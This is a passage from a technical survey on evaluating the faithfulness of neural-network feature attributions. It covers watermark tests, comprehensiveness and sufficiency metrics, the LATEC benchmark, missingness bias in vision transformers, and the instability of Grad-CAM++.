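Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, varied how much networks relied on a planted feature while keeping the test images the same. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained convolutional networks under three conditions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog photograph as more likely to show a dog than a random cat photograph.

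| Watermark in training | AUROC, watermark mostly on dogs | AUROC, watermark on half of each | AUROC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 confirms that the networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Five attribution methods nevertheless gave similar results for all three groups. They assigned pixels in the watermark area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained at most 3%.

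This is a serious problem for anyone who uses heat maps to find shortcuts. Relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers took this as proof that the method reveals what a network has learned. The new results suggest that the method might have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not learned to associate it with horses.

The evidence that the attributions were unfaithful is weaker. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture. Networks that had never seen a watermark also responded to it, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values of the scores, which hides whether the watermark counted towards "dog". A more direct test would add the watermark to a photograph and compare the change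 in each network's output with the attribution.

Part of the effect probably comes from the baseline. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, which left the picture and the task unchanged. Gradient SHAP and one form of relevance propagation then gave the watermarked area less importance than they gave the same area without the watermark. The constant-shift test showed that methods that multiply by the input behave this way even on a linear model. Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) and another form of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark.

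### Designs that force the network to use the planted feature

A planted answer tests faithfulness only if the evaluator has evidence that the network depends on it. The most direct way to get this evidence is to make the planted feature the only source of information about the label. A network that classifies new images accurately must then use at least part of that feature. The cat and dog images did not meet this condition, because the animals still gave information about the label. The two-object images in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came closer, since only one object determined the label.

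A network that must use the planted area may not use all of it. If one square of a tetromino is enough to identify the class, an attribution that omits the other three may be right. Attribution outside the area is better evidence of an error, if the background cannot help the network. Independent noise nearly meets this condition because, as Kindermans and colleagues point out, no choice of weights can cancel noise that has no structure. With smoothed noise, attribution outside the area may accurately describe a network that uses suppressors. XAI-TRIS images with independent noise are therefore a better test of faithfulness than those with smoothed noise, at least for the tasks with fixed shapes.

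The planted feature should be no more conspicuous than its surroundings, or an edge detector will pass the test. A useful control is to train a second network on the same images with labels that depend on a different feature. A method that responds only to the image will give both networks the same heat map. Evaluators can avoid relying on training by writing the model themselves, as Carmichael and Scheirer did with their synthetic formulas, but a method that succeeds on a formula may not succeed on a trained network that has several ways to reach the same answer.

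## Whether different faithfulness metrics agree

Evaluators have no trustworthy set of correct explanations to compare against, so they rely on metrics that need only the model's outputs. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) notes that studies typically use only one or two of these metrics for each property. That is safe only if all faithfulness metrics measure the same thing.

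### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two of the best-known metrics come from work by DeYoung and colleagues on text. Shanklin and colleagues write them, for a chosen set of features R, as

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R),

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the chosen features, and low sufficiency is good because it means those features are enough on their own.

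In a linear model with a fixed baseline, feature i contributes cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to the output. Comprehensiveness is the sum of the contributions inside R, and sufficiency is the sum of those outside it. The two always add up to f(x) − f(x′), so higher comprehensiveness means lower sufficiency. Both metrics therefore rank sets of a given size identically, and an evaluator could report either one.

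For any other model, the sum has an extra term:

comprehensiveness(R) + sufficiency(R) = [f(x) − f(x′)] + interaction,

where the interaction is the four-point difference introduced earlier, with R as one "feature" and everything else as the other. The table shows its effect at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero and only x₁ in the chosen set.

| Function | Output with only x₁ | Output without x₁ | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Interaction |
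|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) | −1 |
| Average: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) | +1 |

Both metrics are right about both functions. Under OR, x₁ is enough but dispensable, and under AND it is indispensable but not enough.

The same effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose a review contains "superb" (x₁), "brilliant" (x₂) and "moving" (x₃), and the output is 0.6 · min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃. Keeping only "superb" leaves 0.6 and keeping only "moving" leaves 0.4, so "superb" has the better sufficiency. But deleting "superb" changes nothing, while deleting "moving" lowers the output by 0.4, so "moving" has the better comprehensiveness. A reversal can occur even when adding a feature never lowers the output, as in the example that Shanklin and colleagues use for their proof.

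### Reliability tests on image metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same marks. They treated each image as an examiner and checked how consistently a metric ranked the explanation methods across images. They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

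They tested two kinds of metric. The first was AOPC, the average drop in output as the first 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels are removed, which they computed once with the highest-ranked pixels removed first and once with the lowest-ranked removed first. The second was a faithfulness correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when only that pixel changes. They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.

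Researchers often treat α values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest α in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels removed first. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which that metric consistently ranked low. For the faithfulness correlation, α was between 0.04 and 0.18. But a low α doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because two equally good methods would swap places in the ranking at random from one image to the next, and a method might really explain some images better than others.

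The reversal between the two versions of AOPC is harder to excuse. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, input times gradient scored best if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, input times gradient scored worst, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of positive-only relevance propagation, scored best. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, so its good score must have come from something other than faithfulness.

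Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge detectors give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the average colour destroys little evidence. The second is that, for methods with negative scores, removing the lowest-ranked pixels removes evidence against the predicted class. This should raise the class's probability, but the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images. These methods did better than random on the 1,600 images with confidence of 80% or less. That looks like saturation, because a probability near 1 can barely rise.

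The two versions could disagree somewhat even in a linear model, because each tests only the 100 pixels at one end of the ranking, and a method can order one end well and the other badly. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong with one network, not as a general finding.

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, ran similar checks with eight explanation methods on ImageNet photographs. Different versions of the same metric agreed well on a ResNet-50, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion and 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion. They then compared insertion with deletion, aligning the two so that a positive correlation meant agreement, and found correlations of −0.64 to −0.72. They conclude that the two metrics reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. Insertion rewards pixels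 that influence the prediction "in a vacuum", while deletion rewards pixels whose removal damages it.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are calculated across images rather than across methods. Suppose method A beats method B on both metrics for every image. On an easy photograph, the class probability stays high even when many pixels are missing, so both methods get a high insertion score, which is good, and a high deletion score, which is bad. On a difficult photograph, both scores are low. Insertion and deletion then correlate negatively across images, although both always rank A above B. Image difficulty can also make versions of one metric seem to agree about methods more than they do. This may be why Vandersmissen and Oramas found such close agreement, while *Back to the Baseline* found that the deletion ranking of methods changed greatly with the baseline.

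Their comparison of whole methods avoids this problem. Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, did better on insertion, while methods with fine-grained maps did better on deletion. Blurring the maps of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad clearly improved their insertion scores and slightly worsened their deletion scores. A third metric multiplies the photograph by the heat map and records the average fall in the class score. For integrated gradients, blurring reduced that fall from 97% to 45%. Since blurring adds no information about the network, part of the difference between the metrics must come from the texture of the maps.

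### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

Klein and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, LATEC. It covers 17 explanation methods, three of which display attention weights, and 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. The inputs are images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three architectures for each type. Some methods don't work with every architecture, which leaves 7,560 combinations.

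Klein and colleagues tested agreement one method at a time. Each metric gives the method a rank among all the methods, and these ranks should be close together if the metrics for a property agree. Unrelated metrics should produce ranks that vary as much as random ranks from 1 to 17, which have a standard deviation of 4.9. They used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ones, and counted how often this happened across datasets and architectures.

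For three forms of SHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases on images. For occlusion, input times gradient, Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and DeepLIFT, they agreed significantly better than random in only about 27% of cases.

Even the 27% figure overstates agreement among the faithfulness metrics, because it averages over all three properties, weighted by the number of metrics, and the complexity metrics almost never disagreed. If the complexity metrics agreed every time, the faithfulness and robustness metrics together passed only about 14% of the time, and the test's threshold lets 10% of purely random rankings pass. For occlusion, the faithfulness ranks never did better than random. But a test on 11 ranks or fewer can easily miss moderate agreement, so a failed test doesn't mean that the metrics were unrelated.

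The benchmark's image rankings illustrate the disagreement. Rank 1 is best, and the spread is the standard deviation over all 11 faithfulness metrics.

| Method | Removing regions | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 5.1 |
| Attention combined with relevance | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 2.7 |

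Occlusion ranked third on the metric that removes whole regions, as occlusion itself does, and 15th on one that deletes pixels in small batches. Ju and colleagues likewise found in text that a method tends to rank higher on metrics that work the way it does. The attention method's ranks varied widely because of other metrics, and it ranked 16th or 17th on three of them.

The close agreement on Kernel SHAP is only weak evidence that the metrics agree in general. Klein and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches but gave Kernel SHAP only ten samples, far too few to estimate 196 scores. The resulting explanations were poor, and rating them as poor is a minimum requirement for any faithfulness metric.

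The amount of disagreement hardly depended on the architecture or the dataset. On the 3D scans, for example, the average standard deviation of the faithfulness ranks was between 3.1 and 3.6 for every architecture and dataset. Changing to another standard network is therefore unlikely to make the metrics agree. But non-linearity could still be a cause of the disagreement, because every network in the benchmark was non-linear. A linear model would have been a useful control.

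Some of the disagreement also comes from how the benchmark processes the explanations. Klein and colleagues discarded negative scores and rescaled each map to make the methods comparable. This does little harm to a metric that uses only the order of the top features, but infidelity compares a predicted change with an actual one, and rescaling alters the prediction. Their "sufficiency" metric measures how often inputs with similar heat maps get the same label, not the effect of keeping the top features. They point out that hardly any of the 50 sampled images share a label, since ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

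Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the spread along with the average rank. This protects against researchers picking one favourable metric, but the average rank still has no clear meaning because it depends on how many versions of the deletion metric are included.

### Graph networks

The problem extends beyond images and text to graph neural networks, which process inputs made of nodes and connections, such as a molecule with its atoms and bonds. An explanation for these networks is usually a part of the graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2024) shows that an explanation with high faithfulness on one metric may be unfaithful on another, and that a metric can be systematically insensitive to important properties of an explanation.

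One of the metrics' most important parameters is how the evaluator alters the graph. Suppose that a network calls a molecule toxic if a certain ring of six bonds is intact. One explanation marks those six bonds, and another marks the ring and six irrelevant bonds. If the evaluator deletes the whole explanation, the ring disappears in both cases, so both explanations look equally necessary. If the evaluator deletes one marked bond at random, the output always changes for the first explanation but only half the time for the second, so only this setting penalises the irrelevant bonds. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing the parameters to suit the task.

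A later paper, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), combines sufficiency with necessity, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, by taking their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. This single score is convenient but does not distinguish OR from AND. If both measures run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best value, x₁ has sufficiency 1 and necessity 0 under OR, and sufficiency 0 and necessity 1 under AND, so the harmonic mean is 0 in both cases.

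### One requirement with parts left open

Shanklin and colleagues propose comparing metrics by dividing each into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgements into a score. They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form, and six of them appear below.

| Metric | Comparisons | How each is judged | How they are combined |
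|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Chosen set removed | Drop in output, larger is better | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top features removed | Drop in output, larger is better | Mean |
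| Sufficiency | Only the chosen set kept | Drop in output, smaller is better | Only one comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | Output, higher is better | Mean |

The table makes it easier to see where two metrics disagree. Comprehensiveness and AOPC judge each comparison the same way and differ only in which comparisons they make. Infidelity and the faithfulness correlation both use the scores themselves, but doubling every score usually changes the infidelity and leaves the correlation unchanged. Tests that alter the network, such as ROAR, don't fit the framework.

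Shanklin and colleagues argue from this that faithfulness is incompletely specified. All the metrics check whether an explanation is true of the model's behaviour, but the same explanation can be interpreted as making different claims. A highlighted phrase could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. A list of scores could predict the effect of removing each part of the input, or only rank the parts. A metric can check a claim only after someone has specified it, and people with different purposes can specify it differently.

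Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reach a similar view of the attribution methods themselves, which can give different but correct values because they measure different things. In their simulated data, one feature has an average of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Its average contribution is about 2 relative to a baseline of zero and about 0 relative to its mean, while its gradient is about 1.

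Shanklin and colleagues argue that different faithfulness metrics define different quantities, because their framework reproduces each metric exactly. If the metrics were measuring one quantity with error, they say, the metrics would appear as different approximations to it. They are replying to the view that some metrics measure a definite quantity badly, and they quote one study's conclusion that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

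This reply is not enough by itself, because two different formulas could be attempts to measure the same property. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electrical one measures a resistance, but people use both to measure temperature, and if the readings differ, at least one thermometer is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that metrics differing in some choices, such as the baseline, could be measuring either the same property or different ones.

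### Telling a different question from a bad measurement

Two faithfulness metrics can disagree because of measurement error or because they measure different properties. If random sampling causes the disagreement, the metrics should converge as the evaluator takes more samples. In the OR and AND examples, the evaluator can compute every output exactly, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency still give opposite results, so the disagreement must come from the difference in what they measure.

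An additive model offers another check, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency must rank any collection of sets the same way on it. If an evaluator's software ranks them differently, the software or the removal procedure is at fault. On a trained network, the evaluator can also measure the interaction between the chosen set and the remaining features. For a fixed set and removal method, this interaction accounts for the whole departure from the additive case. Part of it may still come from the network's reaction to the unusual inputs that removal creates, so the evaluator should repeat the test with more realistic replacements for the removed features. If the metrics then disagree less, the original disagreement was at least partly a measurement error.

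Rong and colleagues' experiment with ROAD came close to this last test. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of methods until the researchers filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels. The evaluator's question was the same before and after this change, so bad measurement caused much of the disagreement. It probably also explains the good score of Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector. The evidence therefore supports each view for some disagreements, and LATEC's overall figures don't separate the two kinds.

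When metrics disagree because they answer different questions, a better metric won't help, and the evaluator has to ask what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. In it, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Suppose the notice may name two factors and the baseline is an applicant with none of these faults.

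| Factors named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | **4** |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and missed payments | **7** | 6.5 |

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Here the values are 3 for missed payments, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for credit history and credit use, so the notice would name missed payments and inquiries, which are also the best pair by sufficiency. Yet correcting only the credit-use entry would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that entry were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

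These notices are meant partly to help applicants find errors and improve their records, which seems to favour comprehensiveness. That purpose also supports a baseline close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know what fell short of it. But it doesn't always favour judging each factor by the effect of correcting it alone. If a lender applies the same penalty for either or both of two faults, an applicant who has both gains nothing by correcting only one, so this method would leave both off the notice.

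## How the assumptions fare in convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers developed most image attribution methods, and most tests of them, on convolutional networks. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which combine information from across an image differently. Klein and colleagues found that metrics disagree to about the same extent on both kinds of network, but this does not show whether a method that works well on one also works well on the other.

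### How networks combine parts of an image

A convolutional layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood, so information spreads across the image gradually over many layers. A cell in the last feature map therefore corresponds roughly to one region of the image.

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An attention layer updates token i with a weighted average over all the tokens,

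Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ,

where q, k and v are vectors that the layer computes from the tokens and d is the length of q and k. With this global attention, any patch can influence any other in a single layer. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the network computes the class scores from that token.

Windowed attention, as in the Swin transformer, limits the average to tokens in the same small window. The windows shift between layers, so information still spreads. Linear attention, as in EfficientViT, replaces the softmax with a simpler function φ:

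φ(qᵢ)ᵀ[Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ] / φ(qᵢ)ᵀ[Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)].

The sums in brackets are the same for every i, so the layer computes them only once, and the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of patches instead of quadratically. Every location uses the same summary of the whole image.

### Blanked pixels and dropped patches

These differences affect the removal assumption first. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so an evaluator has to replace any removed pixels with other values. A transformer accepts a set of tokens of any size, so an evaluator can delete the tokens of the removed patches and keep the other tokens in their original positions.

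*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out patches for a ResNet-50 and dropping tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. The ResNet's predictions drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", as if it were classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. The transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias, and also found it in VGG-16, Inception v3 and a smaller ResNet.

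The bias can keep a removal test from distinguishing a network's own explanation from a random ranking. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet and a vision transformer by removing the top-ranked patches according to four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, the LIME explanation of a copy trained from a different random start, the LIME explanation of the other architecture, and a random order. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanation changed them fastest, followed by the copy's. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out restored the differences between the rankings, but the test then evaluated a different network, as ROAR does.

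The main experiment changes both the architecture and how patches are removed. An appendix separates the two by blacking out pixels for the transformer as well. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further, so both factors contribute. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports a large reduction in the bias of convolutional networks when the mask is applied to the activations inside the network, so that it processes only the visible part of the image.

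Deleting a token may remove more than a piece of the picture. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that in several pretrained transformers, a few patches, mostly in uniform background, develop unusually large internal values and receive much of the class token's attention. *LibraGrad* (2024) suggests that a network may use patches as scratchpads for its own computations, and gives this as a reason to delete tokens, since blacking out a patch leaves the scratchpad in place. But an evaluator who wants to know what the picture content contributed would want to keep the scratchpad.

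In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) later found less benefit from the transformer's ability to ignore masked patches. They studied ViT-B/16 networks trained on medical images. In one example, the network changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour remained visible. They measured bias as the divergence between how often the network predicts each class on masked and on intact images. On one of their three image collections, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and 0.150 when the network ignored the masked patches, as Jain and colleagues recommend. Filling the patches with the average colour reduced it to 0.097.

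A linear correction of the network's outputs reduced the figure to 0.009. But the correction learns to reproduce the original prediction from a masked image, even if the mask covers the tumour, so it may also hide real effects of removing parts of the image. Sridhar and colleagues judged the resulting explanations by sufficiency, which improves whenever a model keeps its prediction with little of the image left. The correction could therefore improve that score without making the explanations more faithful.

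### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, published a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks. They report using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and explaining the class each network predicted. Four of the methods have not come up before or need a word of explanation:

- GradientSHAP averages gradients between the input and random baselines.
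- RISE covers random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the outputs obtained while it was visible.
- Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.
- AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation to attention.

The benchmark measures localization with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random point scores 0.61.

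| Method | ResNet-50 (convolution) | ViT-B/16 (global) | Swin-B (windowed) | MaxViT-S (windows and global grid) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
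| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | – |

The other three networks were PVT-v2, whose tokens attend to a shrunken copy of the whole image; MobileViT, which combines convolution with attention; and the smaller EfficientViT-B1.

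The average rank correlation between two networks' orderings of the methods was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Much of the reordering comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Leaving these two out raises the average correlation to 0.60 and the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 correlation to 0.87.

Grad-CAM located objects well on most of the transformers but scored only 0.70 and 0.55 on the two EfficientViT networks. In the August benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT has a final feature map of 7 by 7 cells, the same size as Swin's. This contradicts a follow-up paper by the same lead author, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the low scores to the lack of a final feature map with spatial positions. But the strength of the features varied only about half as much across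 EfficientViT's map as across Swin's, with a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56 over 20 images. Since linear attention gives every location the same summary of the image, the map may carry too little information about position for Grad-CAM to use. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the attention.

### What localization scores leave out

A high pointing score requires only one well-placed pixel, so Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the object's exact outline. They did this for the six gradient and class activation methods that need little computation. A uniform map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM had perfect pointing scores on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT, but its shares were only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.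 Grad-CAM still failed on linear attention, scoring 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2 against VarGrad's 0.57.

ImageNet objects are usually large and central, which favours any map that peaks near the middle. In *HiLRP*, a fixed bell-shaped blob at the centre of every picture beat all the attribution methods on two measures of overlap with the object. Like an edge detector, the blob contains no information about the network.

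Even an exact outline of an object shows only where the object is, not what the network used. With global attention, a token can also hold information from elsewhere in the image. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) compares the class scores of object and background tokens, using a measure that allows for background tokens scoring higher. If a network stores evidence about a dog in the token for a patch of grass, a map of the tokens can accurately reflect what the network used without highlighting the dog.

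A method can also locate objects well while its scores fail to add up. When the *HiLRP* researchers applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers without special rules for their layers, the scores summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the output on Swin-B. The pointing scores were still between 0.80 and 0.98. The zeros come from normalisation layers whose output stays the same when all their inputs double. For any smooth function f with that property,

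Σᵢ aᵢ ∂f/∂aᵢ = 0,

so input-times-gradient scores at such a layer must cancel, whatever the output is. *HiLRP* avoids this by treating the normalising factor as a constant, but on the same five networks its scores still sum to only 13% to 77% of the output.

*HiLRP* provides better evidence that Grad-CAM is unfaithful on linear attention by comparing it with Shapley values, estimated by removing segments of 50 images. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these values was 0.52 on a small Swin and 0.45 on PVT-v2, but only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2, where integrated gradients reached 0.28. This comparison doesn't depend on where the object is, but it requires the removal assumption.

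### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM++ did well on ResNet-50 but fell to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM scored 0.93. The average max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ also rose from 0.19 to 17.2. The cause is how Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to improve heat maps of pictures that contain several objects of the same class. Their derivation starts by assuming that the class score is a linear sum of the feature maps,

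Y = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ.

This holds for a network that averages each map and then applies a linear layer, as ResNet-50 does. Grad-CAM++ builds the weight of each map from its positive gradients,

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ αᵏᵢⱼ ReLU(∂Y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ),

and differentiates the linear sum twice to find

αᵏᵢⱼ = Y″ / (2Y″ + Y‴ Σₐᵦ Aᵏₐᵦ),

where Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ. A purely linear score would make both derivatives zero, so the method uses the exponential of the score, Y = exp(S). If S is linear or piecewise linear in the feature maps and has gradient g at position (i, j), the formula reduces to

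α = 1 / (2 + g Σₐᵦ Aᵏₐᵦ).

In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) found that most software uses this short form. They also reject the derivation because it treats α as a constant, although α depends on A. They compare this to solving αx = x² for α by differentiating both sides as if α were constant, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x.

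On VGG-16, α was usually close to 0.5, so Grad-CAM++ produced nearly the same maps as Grad-CAM restricted to positive gradients. But over 10,000 photographs the most extreme values were about −1.4 million and 560,000, because the denominator sometimes came close to zero. These extremes should not affect the maps on VGG-16. Its last feature maps pass through a ReLU, so they contain no negative values and only a negative g can bring the denominator near zero. The ReLU in the formula for wₖ then multiplies α by zero.

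A transformer lacks this protection because its token features can be negative. The table compares a feature map that sums to 20 with one that sums to −20.

| Gradient g | α when the map sums to 20 | α when the map sums to −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 0.251 | 50 |
| 0.101 | 0.249 | −50 |

A 2% change in the gradient reverses the sign of a huge weight in the last column. In a network that averages its maps and applies a linear layer, g Σ A is the map's contribution to the class score, which is usually small because many maps contribute. In ViT-B/16, the path from the patches to the score passes through the class token's softmax, so the score is not a linear sum of the maps. g can also be large at a few patches, so g Σ A can easily reach −2.

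Nishankar and colleagues give a similar account based on the full formula. They argue that under global attention, the third-derivative terms vary in sign across patches and can cancel the second-derivative term. They tested this account by using a separate implementation to record max-sensitivity for each of 100 images.

| Network | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Images with no usable Grad-CAM++ map |
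|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| MobileViT | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.22 (0.25) | 1.7 | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 23,000 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 (1.48) | 0.84 (1.94) | 70 | 10 |

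Judged by the medians, Grad-CAM++ is about ten times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. The averages differ by a factor of 90 because a few images dominate them. Grad-CAM uses the same gradients and stays stable on ViT-B/16, so the instability comes from the arithmetic of Grad-CAM++. In the max(3x₁, 3x₂) example, by contrast, the explanation changed because the function's slope changed.

The results fit the explanation well for ViT-B/16 but less well for the other networks. PVT-v2's attention also covers the whole image, yet Grad-CAM++ was stable on it. On every network except ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ uses the final feature map, which comes after all the attention layers. The derivatives in α are taken only through the layers between that map and the class score, so they don't pass through the attention layers. The failures on MaxViT-S and EfficientViT must have another cause, perhaps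 non-linear layers between the final map and the class score.

### Stability and faithfulness of the other methods

Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with an average max-sensitivity of 0.09. It computes

R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_(L−1),

where A_L holds the attention weights of layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention mechanisms, and the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection. The map shows how much of each patch reaches the class token by this reckoning. Since the class score never enters the formula, the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". The maps were nearly flat, and the pointing score of 0.64 was barely above that of a random point. Background patches that attract attention for internal reasons could add to the problem. Rollout's stability is therefore close to that of a constant explanation.

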